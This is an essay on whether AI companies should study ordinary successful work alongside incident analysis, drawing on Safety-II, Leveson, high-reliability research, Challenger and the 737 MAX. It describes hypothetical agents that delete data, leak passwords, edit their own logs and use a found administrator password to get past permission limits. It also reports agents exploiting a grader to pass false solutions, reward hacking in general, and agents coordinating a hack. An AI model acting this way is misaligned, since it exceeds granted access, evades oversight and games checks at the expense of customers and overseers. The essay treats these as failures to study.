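# Whether Learning from Success Should Replace or Complement Failure Analysis in AI Safety

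## What it means to learn from success and from failure

Organisations that run dangerous technology learn about safety mostly through failure analysis, the study of accidents, incidents, near misses and failed tests to find what contributed to them. Safety-II, a school of safety thinking with a following in aviation and healthcare, holds that these organisations should study how work ordinarily goes right. Its supporters do not always seem to agree on whether that study should complement failure analysis or replace it. The same question now arises for companies that build and run AI systems. It concerns what people in these companies learn about their own work, not the training of models on examples of good behaviour.

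In a hypothetical case, an AI company runs 1,000 tasks in a day with software agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step jobs such as editing code or moving data with little supervision. A monitoring program halts three of the tasks for unsafe behaviour. One agent was deleting a customer's live database and had erased an hour of orders before the halt. Another had tried to post a file of passwords to a public website, and the upload failed only because the site was down. The third had edited the script that logs its actions, but the edit harmed nobody. The other 997 tasks finished without being halted. The company has only a few reviewers, so it must choose which tasks they should study.

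### Safety-I and Safety-II

Most safety departments would start with the three halted tasks and probably stop there. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel and three co-authors call this habit Safety-I in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a 2013 white paper from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. Safety-I defines safety as the absence of accidents, so its aim is to have as few things as possible go wrong. Its method, "find and fix", is to look for a failure, trace its causes, then remove them or put up a barrier. A risk that somebody has judged unacceptable sets off the same routine, even if there has been no accident.

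Safety-II is the view that safety is the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so the aim is for as many things as possible to go right. The white paper gives the example that if one event in 10,000 fails, 9,999 do not, and safety departments have almost no data, models or staff devoted to the 9,999. Actual failure rates vary widely. Airlines had 75 accidents in 37.5 million flights in 2012, or one in 500,000. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a healthcare version of the white paper with the same title, puts the failure rate in hospitals at between a few percent and 10 percent of patients. The invented company's rate of three halts in 1,000 is between the airline and hospital rates.

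Trying to reduce failures and trying to increase successes lead to different investigations. Safety-I assumes that good and bad outcomes have different origins: either the system worked or something in it broke. Safety-II assumes that both grow out of the same everyday work, so an investigator of the deleted database begins by asking how the company's other database jobs usually go well. Suppose she finds that engineers routinely make a backup before handing such a job to an agent, though no procedure requires it, and that on this day the backup tool was slow and somebody skipped the backup. She has found a safeguard that the company did not know it had. A good conventional inquiry might have found it too, but one that stopped at the agent's excessive permissions would not have.

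Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticises both definitions. In *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026), she argues that no industry has ever practised Safety-I as Hollnagel describes it. Hospitals, for example, sterilise instruments without waiting for an infection. She also finds "goes right" too vague to work with, because a chemical plant can meet its daily quota while poisoning the land around it. She defines safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders consider unacceptable.

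The complaint about vagueness is the more serious one for AI. The 997 quiet tasks went right in the sense that the customer received working code, but the count does not show whether they also went right in the sense that no agent left a security hole behind.

### Work as people imagine it and as they do it

Safety-II comes from resilience engineering, a research field that studies how systems and people adapt to disturbance. Two of the field's terms recur throughout the debate: work-as-imagined, which is what procedures describe and what designers and managers suppose happens, and work-as-done, which is what people actually do.

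*The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, De Vos and colleagues, 2022) gives an anecdotal example from a hospital. A secretary kept a personal checklist of how surgical patients should manage their blood-thinning medicine, although this was not formally her job. When a treatment plan looked unusual, she phoned the physician to ask whether this was deliberate. No process chart would have shown this check, and a reorganisation could have removed it without anybody noticing.

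Practice can also fall short of the rules. A company may require an engineer to review whatever an agent produces, and the review may formally take place but still miss defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents. The participants did check the agents' work, for example by running tests, but their checks never turned up the particular evidence they needed to notice a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed level from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied substantially. Rules can also be too narrow. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) sorts the oversight that developers do into four forms: setting limits before they delegate, planning jointly with the agent, watching it run, and checking the result. A policy that covers only the final check leaves out most of that work.

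People depart from written instructions because the instructions never cover every situation, and because time, staff or information run short. EUROCONTROL calls the result performance variability. The adjustments are approximate but mostly good enough. Verhagen and colleagues describe an emergency department where the work instructions assume that there is capacity for every patient who arrives. Often there is not, so clinicians order tests early, move between patients while results come in, and borrow space from an assessment unit. An engineer with forty agent outputs to approve before evening does something similar when he skims the routine ones to save time for the risky ones. This is usually sensible, but sometimes the flaw is in an output that looked routine. This is what Safety-II's proponents mean when they call variability the source of both success and failure.

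They say this about people and organisations, and treat technical components as things that either function or fail. An AI agent doesn't fit this division well because it is a technical component whose behaviour can change from one run to the next.

Resilience engineers look for four abilities in an organisation, which Verhagen and colleagues illustrate with a hospital in the COVID-19 pandemic:

- Monitoring: the hospital tracks how many COVID patients it has admitted and how many staff are off sick. The AI company would track halts, and how long outputs wait for review.
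- Responding: the hospital changes rosters and moves non-urgent services elsewhere. The AI company would suspend one type of task, or bring in more reviewers.
- Anticipating: the hospital projects what the expected rise in infections will do to its capacity. The AI company would work out what happens to review when the next model takes on jobs ten times as long.
- Learning: the hospital looks back on earlier waves and asks what worked and why. The AI company would do so after a bad week, and after an ordinary one.

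### Incidents, near misses, precursors, hazards and root causes

AI specialists have not settled all the vocabulary of failure analysis. An incident is an event in which harm occurred, such as the deleted orders. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) also uses "incident" only for actual harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as the password upload that failed because a website was down. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on the reporting of AI security incidents, considers near misses a valuable source of learning.

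Current definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near harm counts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near harm as well as harm, while other definitions, including some in law, do not. The paper also found that AI has no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses, although mature high-risk industries treat such monitoring as a formal part of detection. An AI company that wants to study its near misses therefore has to decide for itself what to record.

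A precursor is a smaller, recoverable event that shares causes with a possible catastrophe. The National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) describes it as a situation with some, but not all, of the ingredients of a worse one. The agent that edited its own log is an example, because an agent would need to be able to hide its actions to do serious damage unseen. The password upload could be both a near miss and a precursor, since "incident" and "near miss" classify events by whether harm followed, and "precursor" by what might follow another time.

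How broadly to define an accident precursor is a practical choice. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) includes all conditions, events and sequences that lead up to accidents, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the term only for events above a set severity. A high threshold misses unexpected dangers, and a low one gives reviewers too many false alarms. The report adds that a precise threshold may be impossible for a new or immature technology, a description that fits AI agents well.

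Leveson uses "hazard" to mean a system state that can lead to a loss, and such a state can exist even when no event occurs. If every agent held credentials that reached the live database, the hazard was present in all 1,000 tasks, including the 997 that finished without incident. Hazard analysis means working out, before any accident, how a system could reach a dangerous state and what would prevent it. Here, engineers might issue credentials that cannot delete anything. This method requires neither a past failure nor a past success, and a debate limited to those two sources tends to overlook it.

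A root cause is the supposed ultimate source of a failure, which, if fixed, would stop the failure from happening again. For the deleted database, an investigator might name the missing permission check. Hollnagel and Leveson, who usually disagree, both distrust the idea, as do many software engineers in practice. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) examined 13 incident reports from companies such as GitHub, Cloudflare and Slack and extracted 50 stated lessons. The lessons concerned how the failure began, how responders detected it, how it spread, what the responders did and how automation affected its course. Some came from actions that had worked as intended, and others from problems that had not occurred but, on reflection, could have. The sample is small and the findings are preliminary, but they show that failure analysis can already include a good deal of learning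 from success.

### Three things called success

That last finding concerns one of at least three kinds of success, which EUROCONTROL distinguishes in a closing note on method.

Exceptional performance is work that goes far better than usual, such as a reviewer spotting a subtle flaw in ten thousand lines of agent-written code. Recovery is responding well once trouble has started, as when an engineer restores the customer's orders within minutes of the halt. Uneventful everyday work is the 997 tasks that went smoothly, including the small adjustments that prevented problems.

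Safety-II is chiefly about uneventful everyday work. The white paper draws all outcomes as a bell curve, with accidents in the left tail, exceptional performance in the right tail and ordinary days in the broad middle, which safety managers generally ignore. A company that gives a monthly prize for the best rescue is learning from success, but only from recoveries, and could do so for years without finding out how its engineers do routine work. Evidence that one kind of study works is therefore weak evidence that another does.

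Safety-II studies the whole curve, including accidents and near misses. Some readers have concluded from its emphasis on the middle of the curve that it means studying only successes. Safety Differently's *What Safety-II Isn't*, by a practitioner who helped develop the approach, calls this perhaps the most common misconception. Both white papers tell managers to learn from what fails as well as from what succeeds, and to stay alert to the possibility of failure.

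### Replace, add or rebalance

The replacement claim is that organisations should learn from success instead of analysing failures. The complement claim is that they should add learning from success to the failure analysis they already do. A milder claim than either is that they should only change how they divide their effort between the two.

Suppose the company's reviewers have 100 hours and now spend them all on the three halted tasks. On the replacement claim, all 100 hours move to the quiet tasks. On the complement claim, the 100 hours stay on the halted tasks and the company adds more for the quiet ones. On the milder claim, perhaps 30 of the 100 hours move to the quiet tasks. A company that cannot hire more reviewers can act on the complement claim only by rebalancing the hours it has, and must then ask what its reviewers would have learned about the halted tasks in those 30 hours.

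Safety-II's founding texts mostly present learning from success as a complement to failure analysis. EUROCONTROL states that the way ahead lies "not in a replacement of Safety-I by Safety-II" but in combining them, and Hollnagel and colleagues repeat the sentence in 2015. Other passages lean further toward replacement. The 2013 epilogue asks managers to stop limiting their investigations to incidents. The corresponding line in 2015 begins "Instead of conducting investigations after the event", which alone would mean replacement, but the sentence goes on to ask only for "some resources" for events that go right. Both versions also tell managers to choose events by frequency rather than severity, which would give rare disasters lower priority. Leveson quotes a stronger line from Hollnagel's 2014 book, to the effect that it matters more for things to go right than for things not to go wrong.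 That line ranks the two aims but does not call for an end to accident investigation.

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that Safety-II complements Safety-I rather than replacing or extending it, and that the right balance depends on the work. Checklists and standard routines suit repeatable, controllable processes. Variable work, such as caring for patients with several interacting illnesses, requires people to have room to adjust, and extra barriers can make matters worse. An AI company is likely to have both kinds of work among the 1,000 tasks of a single day.

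## The argument for studying ordinary successful work

Safety-II's case rests on four premises, all of which appear in EUROCONTROL's white paper:

1. Things go right far more often than they go wrong.
2. Successes and failures arise from the same everyday adjustments.
3. People keep work safe by adapting to conditions, and not only by complying with procedures.
4. Frequent events are easier to study and change than rare ones.

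Suppose all four are true. An organisation that studies only its failures then ignores most of the evidence about how its work gets done, including the part it could most easily act on. It should study ordinary work as well. But nothing in the four premises gives it a reason to stop studying failures, because none of them concerns how much a failure can teach. The replacement claim needs a further premise:

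5. Once an organisation understands its everyday work, failure analysis adds little.

If the invented AI company's reviewers spend all 100 hours on the three halted tasks, they will probably spend the last few repeating earlier work. They might learn more by spending those hours on the 997 tasks that nobody halted, which is a reason to move some of the hours. To move all of them, the company would have to believe that reviewers would learn less from the first hour on the deleted database than from the hundredth hour on tasks that nobody halted.

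### What counts as going right

The arithmetic behind premise 1 is hard to dispute. Western-built jets had one hull loss for every 5 million flights in 2012. Leveson objects, most fully in a 2020 report on Hollnagel's books, that nobody has defined what the other flights did right. Late arrivals that save fuel may satisfy an airline's chief executive but not its passengers. A hospital that cuts staff to raise profits has made something go right, but it has probably become less safe. More things can therefore go right while the number of accidents stays the same or rises.

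She does not think a narrower definition helps either. If "goes right" just means that no accident happens, Hollnagel's claim that it matters more for things to go right than for things not to go wrong compares avoiding accidents with itself.

Her other complaint about the count is that it confuses safety with reliability. A reliable component does what its specification requires, whereas safety depends on the surroundings. Leveson's simplest example is a gun that fires every time somebody pulls the trigger, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping mall. The 2020 report gives two real cases. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a guidance unit that had worked safely in Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, and the unit contributed to the rocket's loss on its first launch. At Warsaw, an Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain and the pilots tried to slow it with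 reverse thrust. The software blocked this because its signals indicated that the aircraft was still in the air, where reverse thrust is dangerous, and the aircraft hit a mound at the end of the runway. No component had failed, and a tally of earlier landings would have counted the software as a success every time.

The best defence of Safety-II is to tighten its definition of success. EUROCONTROL refers to "intended and acceptable outcomes", so a company could count a task as successful only if it achieved its purpose and stayed within stated safety limits. Someone would have to do hazard analysis to set those limits before anyone could count successes, so even this definition, which seems to meet the objection, depends on the work Leveson wanted done in the first place.

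Frequency also doesn't account for severity. If one failure in 10,000 does 50,000 times as much harm as an ordinary success does good, its harm outweighs the good of the other 9,999 cases combined. Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, observes that the literature on Safety I and Safety II deals with risk only to a limited degree.

### Whether successes and failures have the same origins

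Hollnagel writes that things "basically happen in the same way" whatever the outcome. Leveson finds it hard to see what he could mean, since a driver who avoids a collision by braking in time has done something different from one who brakes too late and crashes. She argues that investigators already know why drivers usually brake, because drivers are trained to and the pedal is designed for it, but still need to find out why this driver braked too late.

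Yet one of her own cases supports the premise. A nurse did not give a patient a medicine before surgery, and the patient came to harm. She had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had followed. This operation was of a new kind that required the medicine, but nobody had told her. The physician and the nurse did not discuss the medicine when handing over the patient, because they had never needed to, and the electronic record did not show whose job it was to give it. Everybody involved thought somebody else was giving it. The nurse had done what she always did, and an investigator who began by asking how the handover usually worked would have found the explanation quickly.

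However, the hospital found all this by investigating a failure, and only after the failure had happened three times. The case is good evidence that the same routine can produce both success and harm. It is also evidence against premise 5, because the gap went unnoticed through years of uneventful handovers.

EUROCONTROL's white paper does attribute some accidents to plain malfunctions, and it treats most adverse events as relatively simple. It also says that something which goes wrong has usually gone right many times before, except in the case of "major disasters". That exception matters for AI because the worst outcomes may have no ordinary counterpart to study.

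### Adaptation and compliance

Some of the best support for premise 3 comes from a critic of Safety-II. In *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, Lawton (2018) looks back on her doctoral research into railway shunters, the workers who couple and uncouple trains. In Britain in the late 1980s, the job killed about one shunter in 1,000 each year. Lawton, a psychologist, trained as a shunter and spent many hours in their cabins to find out why they broke the safety rules. They were mostly trying to get the job done despite two-way radios that did not work, curved sidings that hid the driver from view, and coupling poles that were sometimes so awkward that the men had to stand between the carriages.

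The shunters' example shows that written rules can be a poor guide to real work. Their adaptations kept the trains moving, but the job had a very high death rate, so the example doesn't show that adaptation kept the work safe.

Aircraft carriers are a more favourable example. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations at sea. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, and the researchers expected officers to run it according to written procedures. They were surprised by how flexibly the crew worked day to day. One reason may be that the operation is too complicated for written procedures to cover. The researchers concluded that nobody, on or off the ship, could know the content and sequence of every task needed to fly the aircraft safely and on time.

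Leveson agrees that people have to adapt, and says that engineers keep them in automated systems for that reason. However, following the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, she argues that their ability to rescue a situation depends on the system's design. They can do so only if the design lets them notice that something is wrong, gives them accurate information while there is still time, and provides a means to intervene. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami flooded a basement containing electrical equipment that the operators needed, and their instruments stopped working. The operators were highly trained and tried to respond, but the design left them few means of doing so.

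Hollnagel claims that organisations cannot prevent failures by constraining how people work, because the constraints would harm good outcomes too. She also rejects this claim. Airlines require pilots to lock the cockpit door. The lock once helped cause a disaster, when a Germanwings co-pilot shut the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, but she judges such cases much less likely than an attack from the cabin.

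A Safety-II supporter can accept most of this. In *Safety II professionals*, Provan, Woods and colleagues contrast safety through centralised control with safety through "guided adaptability". If adaptation needs guiding, somebody has to decide where people may depart from the plan and equip them to do it. Premise 3 remains defensible in this form, although it is less distinctive than it first appeared.

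Lawton also warns that managers who learn to praise staff for coping may never fix the problems the staff are coping with. For example, a supervisor who admires a shunter for managing without a working radio has less reason to repair it.

### Frequent events and the reviewers' time

EUROCONTROL gives several reasons for premise 4. Everyday events are small and uncomplicated, so managers can watch them, change them and foresee most of the side effects. The white paper also argues that safety measures are easy to cut when money is short, because a manager cannot prove that they prevented an accident. An improvement to everyday work pays for itself even if no accident would have happened without it.

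One objection is that there is too much successful work to review. Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh (2018), in *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, point out that health services already collect more incident reports than they can use, and that nobody has analysed many of them. They are therefore wary of trying to review the far larger number of episodes that went well. At the invented AI company, the quiet tasks outnumber the halted ones by more than 300 to one.

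Hollnagel replies, in a passage from his 2014 book that Leveson quotes, that nobody has to review every success. A description of ordinary work and the variability managers should expect in it provides "one generic case instead of many specific ones". He thinks the problem of volume lies with failure analysis, whose databases run to hundreds of thousands of reports. Leveson answers that the US accident investigators' database has 1,574 reports for 2019, which is manageable, and that most industries already describe daily activity in job descriptions. The difficulty is predicting how the work will vary. She has investigated many accidents in which the operators behaved in ways that made sense afterwards but that nobody could have predicted.

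Both seem to be right, but about different kinds of problems. A reviewer who watches 20 uneventful tasks could learn that engineers make backups without being asked, but skip them when the tool is slow. Sampling makes this kind of study practical, but if just one of the 997 tasks contains a dangerous flaw, a random sample of 20 has only about a 2 percent chance of including it.

The easiest things to change also may not be the ones that most need changing. Lawton describes hospital wards that reduce falls by restricting patients' movement. The patients go home weaker and may fall there instead. Wards can't control many of the conditions behind accidents, such as poorly designed equipment and low staffing, and even hospitals can't control some of them. Lawton is criticizing quick fixes made after incidents, but quick fixes to everyday work could go wrong in the same way.

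### Whether Safety-I is a caricature

Much of Safety-II's appeal comes from the contrast with Safety-I, but Leveson regards Safety-I as a straw man. She writes that in 40 years in the field she never met an engineer who believed designers could foresee everything that might go wrong. Engineers call what they cannot foresee "unknown unknowns".

Her counterexample is SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme to keep submarines from flooding and help them recover if they do. Before the loss of the USS *Thresher* in 1963, the navy lost a submarine in peacetime every two or three years. By 2020 it had gone 57 years without losing one that was in the programme. The programme investigates incidents, as every industry does, but most of its effort goes into safety culture, training, documentation, certification and audits. It therefore does not fit Hollnagel's account of safety management as mainly reactive.

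Safety-I describes submarine engineering poorly, but it is a recognisable description of some hospital safety departments. Leveson concedes that workplace safety comes closest to it, and that healthcare has put much of its effort into investigating harm after the event. As EUROCONTROL defines it, Safety-I also covers known risks, so it was never purely reactive.

Lawton replies that poor practice in healthcare does not refute the theory. Hospitals receive few incident reports and give little feedback to the staff who write them. Whatever an investigation finds, they often respond by writing a new procedure or by disciplining and retraining somebody. None of this follows from the original theory, under which investigators look for causes in equipment, workload and management. James Reason, one of the theory's founders, encouraged Lawton to join the shunters at work, so she was studying work-as-done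 within Safety-I well before Safety-II was named. Carson-Stevens and colleagues similarly argue that failure analysis has helped people understand unsafe systems, but that healthcare has found few reliable ways to turn that understanding into lasting change. They are encouraged by PINCER, a trial in which pharmacists used information technology to reduce medication errors, because it grew out of descriptive research and was clinically effective and cost-effective.

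Safety-II's supporters can answer that if organisations have misapplied a method for decades, the method is probably partly to blame. When an inquiry begins with harm, people tend to look for a culprit. Lawton partly agrees. She thinks treating workarounds as resilience instead of errors might reduce shame and blame in healthcare. But she can also imagine Safety-II going wrong, with managers identifying "excellent" practice and turning it into new rules for everyone else. If that happened, Safety-II's supporters would no doubt say the managers had misapplied it.

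### Whether everyday work can teach enough

Few people openly defend Premise 5. Hollnagel comes closest, in passages Leveson quotes from his books. In 2014 he wrote that Safety-II reduces the need for large databases of accidents and incidents, and in 2018 that efforts to make everything go well should replace efforts to prevent things from going wrong. But Leveson also reports that the 2014 book ends by recommending both approaches.

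One argument for the premise depends on understanding ordinary work completely. If failures come from unusual combinations of ordinary adjustments, a complete understanding would include those combinations, and a failure would teach nothing new. But such an understanding may be out of reach, because Leveson argues that accidents happen when designers' assumptions turn out to be false, and that often nobody can tell they are false until something fails. For example, the designers of the braking software presumably believed that they understood landings before the Warsaw accident.

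Leveson goes further, saying that engineers learn "very little from what goes right". This is probably too strong. SUBSAFE depends heavily on audits and training in normal operation, and she agrees that operators have to learn from experience on the job. But premise 5 is false if failures reveal even some things that successes do not. She gives the example of the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. The reports have led to changes in cockpit design, and they contain information about people's behaviour that, in her view, would ordinarily come out only after a serious accident.

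Research on high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology with unusually few accidents, is even harder to reconcile with the replacement claim. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that this research began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, and it is a deliberate study of success. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises what researchers found at nuclear power plants, on aircraft carriers and in the electrical grid. One common attribute was a "preoccupation with failure". People in these organisations believe there are ways to fail that they have not yet seen, and they treat a period without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. According to Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of the same research, they "assume that each day will be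 a bad day".

Researchers who studied successful organisations found that people there were studying failure. A company that replaced failure analysis with copying successful organisations would therefore end up doing failure analysis anyway. The claim that learning from success should complement failure analysis doesn't have this problem. Much of the rest of the researchers' list is what is now called Safety-II. It includes close attention to current operations and a commitment to resilience, and Dietterich describes staff who rehearse new combinations of familiar procedures to become good at improvising.

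It is less certain how far these habits explain the good records. Leveson objects that researchers define such organisations by their low accident rates, which does not show that the principles produced those rates. She adds that organisations which followed the principles "religiously" had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, and cites the inquiries into the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. To establish whether the principles reduce accidents, researchers would need to compare safe organisations with similar ones that are less safe.

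### Adaptation by staff and by AI agents

Writers on AI safety have adopted the idea anyway. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) both present preoccupation with failure as a model, although the 2023 paper adds that high-reliability practices are "not a panacea" for AI. A forum post, *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, gives one reason for caution. Carrier crews and plant operators repeat roughly the same tasks and usually find out soon when something has gone wrong. AI researchers get slower and less clear feedback, so they have less chance to learn which of their adaptations are safe.

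Premise 3 still seems plausible for the staff of an AI company. An engineer who notices odd behaviour in an agent and holds up a release to look into it does something no procedure can fully replace. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) argues that organisations should give such people a channel for reporting and explicit protection when they slow the work down. It cites a study of 51 manufacturing teams in which members who felt safe to speak up also did more to learn from their work. It also notes that current AI studies mostly measure how well people perform tasks and how much they rely on the system, so direct evidence on resilience is still missing. Leveson's conditions apply here too. A reviewer who sees an agent's log an hour after the agent has finished is too late to stop anything it did, however well she can adapt.

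Premise 3 is much less safe when applied to the agents themselves. Suppose an agent is assigned to update a customer's records, but its credentials do not allow it to write to the database. It searches the company's files, finds an administrator's password, and uses it to finish the job. No monitor stops it, so the task is counted among the 997. The agent adjusted to the conditions and got the work done when the official way was blocked. Under premise 3 that is praiseworthy in people, but hardly anybody would want the company to learn how to encourage it in agents.

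There are several reasons to treat adaptations by human workers and AI agents differently. The shunters risked their own lives when they bent the rules, whereas an agent bears no comparable risk. Lawton could work beside the shunters until she understood why they did so, but an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones. A human workaround usually spreads from one colleague to another, while many agents running on the same model may find the same workaround on the same day.

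A company cannot simply forbid its agents to adapt, because customers pay for agents that can deal with situations nobody specified. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) notes that human organisations deal with the unforeseen either by planning in advance or by adapting on the fly. A company can similarly plan some of its agents' work and let them adapt in the rest. Leveson's account of standard safety engineering, in which variation becomes a safety concern only when it goes outside safe boundaries, suggests where to allow adaptation. An agent might be free to reorder its steps or rewrite its own faulty code, but have no means of acquiring new permissions.

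The same test applies to people, since an engineer who skims forty outputs before evening may also cross a boundary without noticing. But staff who work around a rule have usually earned some presumption of good faith, and the rule itself may need changing. When an agent works around a limit, the company should treat the workaround as a precursor, even if the customer is happy with the result. A reviewer who read only the halted tasks would have missed the case of the borrowed password.

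## Telling a safe success from a lucky one

Even a reviewer who reads the tasks with no reported problems may misjudge the agent that used an administrator's password. The customer's record is correct and nobody lost any data, so if she judges by the result, she will file the task as an example of good work.

A success is weak evidence that the method was safe, because reckless work also succeeds most of the time. Suppose careful agents fail at one task in 1,000, reckless agents fail at one in 20, and a reviewer starts with even odds on which kind did the task. A success should move her to only about 1.05 to 1 in favour of a careful agent, while a failure should move her to 50 to 1 in favour of a reckless one. A long run of successes is better evidence, but she has to judge this particular task.

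### Sound process, good outcome

Whether work was sound and whether it ended well are separate questions, and AI agents have already produced all four combinations of sound or unsound work with good or bad outcomes. DeepMind had 100 agents work together on 71 open mathematical problems, with an automated grader checking their answers. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the agents correctly solved 37 problems in just under an hour. Then one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the grader. The method spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes they had used it to get false solutions to the other 34 past the grader.

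Sound work can also be marked as a failure, though this mismatch is less familiar. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. An agent that wrote correct code failed that test, and the software labelled its work as rejected. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case where the work was unsound and also ended badly, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company.

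| | Good recorded outcome | Bad recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sound process | DeepMind's agents solve 37 problems correctly (Import AI) | Agents write correct code and fail a faulty test (Vaid) |
| Unsound process | The same agents "solve" 34 more by exploiting the grader (Import AI) | OpenAI agents coordinate to hack another company (Anderson) |

A reviewer doing failure analysis would start with the right-hand column and catch the hack, but would waste some time on the correct code before somebody noticed the bad test. A reviewer learning from success would start with the left-hand column, where the 37 and the 34 look alike, so picking one of DeepMind's 71 "solved" problems at random would have meant almost an even chance of studying a cheat.

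The borrowed password belongs in the same cell as the 34 false solutions, but for a different reason. The agent with the password produced the right result and was lucky that nothing went wrong on the way. The 34 solutions only appeared to be right. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) explains how this happens. Developers train models to score well on measures that stand in for what they want, such as passing tests in place of working code. A model can then learn reward hacking, which means scoring highly in a way the developers did not intend.

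Although a better check of the result would expose a false success, a reviewer can recognise a lucky one only by looking at how the work was done, because it passes every such check.

### How people judge a risk that paid off

People find it hard to tell a safe success from a lucky one even when they have all the relevant facts. They tend to judge a decision by its result, which psychologists call outcome bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* repeats a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed. All of them rated the decision to operate on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

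The decision was the same in both versions, and it looks reasonable. Without the operation, the man can expect to live ten more years. With it, he has a 92 percent chance of living about 15 more, for an average of 13.8 years even before counting the relief from pain. Participants still rated the decision more favourably when they knew the operation had succeeded.

Managers who judge in this way will tend to promote lucky people. In *Bold or reckless?*, respondents compared employees whose risk had paid off with employees who had avoided the risk. On a scale where 50 percent meant both employees had equal chances, they put the successful risk-taker's chances at 79 percent for promotion and 27 percent for losing the job in a downsizing. These are predictions about imaginary workplaces, but they suggest what employees expect employers to reward.

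The experiments closest to safety work are about near misses, where chance prevented a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the manager with the success, and the manager with the failure significantly differently.

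In a second set of studies, participants had to make a risky choice themselves. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone data on past failures but gave only one group a final paragraph about near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option.

Dillon and Tinsley found that the participants felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of how likely a failure was. So although surviving a danger is some evidence that the danger is smaller than it seemed, that reasoning did not explain their choice well. Giving managers better risk figures may therefore not solve the problem, because a manager could quote the right figure and still take the risk.

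A later paper, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), is more encouraging. It found that people take more risks after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that did not happen, but take more precautions if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The invented company could accurately describe its failed password upload as "upload unsuccessful, no data exposed" or as "the passwords would be public now if the website had been working". A manager who reads the second version is more likely to act on it.

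These experiments used written scenarios, so they show a tendency in judgement but don't measure how many accidents it causes. Organisations can also counteract this tendency to some extent. According to Design World, research by Madsen found that NASA recorded its near misses better and made more use of them when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the projects.

### Challenger

This habit had already contributed to the loss of NASA's space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed in cold weather. Under the original design, no hot gas should have reached the O-rings, but on several earlier flights it did, and it damaged some of them. Every shuttle came home. Engineers and managers studied the damage and decided that a certain amount was acceptable.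 When later flights came back with more, they accepted that too.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who investigated the accident, called this the normalisation of deviance. A group departs from its own standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. The next departure then looks small because people measure it from the new standard. Nobody has to be reckless for this to happen. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the danger, but they worked in many separate teams and the organisation never put their knowledge together.

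The *Challenger* accident is often cited as a warning against trusting success, but it is also a good argument for studying successes properly. On the evening before the launch, engineers discussed whether cold worsened damage to the seals. They looked at the flights with damaged seals and found no clear pattern, since some had launched in warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later added the flights with no damage. Seals were damaged on only three of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66 degrees Fahrenheit (19 °C) or above, but on all four flights at 63 degrees (17 °C) or below, and *Challenger* launched in colder weather than any of these flights.

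The engineers knew what to look for because of the damaged seals, but they also needed the uneventful flights to see the pattern. Counting safe returns would not have helped. This is what we would expect if learning from success complements failure analysis, and it does not support replacing failure analysis or studying only failures.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

People at NASA became used to a known problem in one vehicle, whereas Boeing's mistake with the 737 MAX was to rely on a subsystem's good record in a different aircraft. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing added a subsystem to the MAX that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful performance on the KC-46, a military tanker, was sufficient evidence that it was safe.

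The subsystem on the MAX differed from the tanker's in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. The tanker's version, for example, used two sensors, while the MAX's relied on one. When that sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly forced the nose down. Two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

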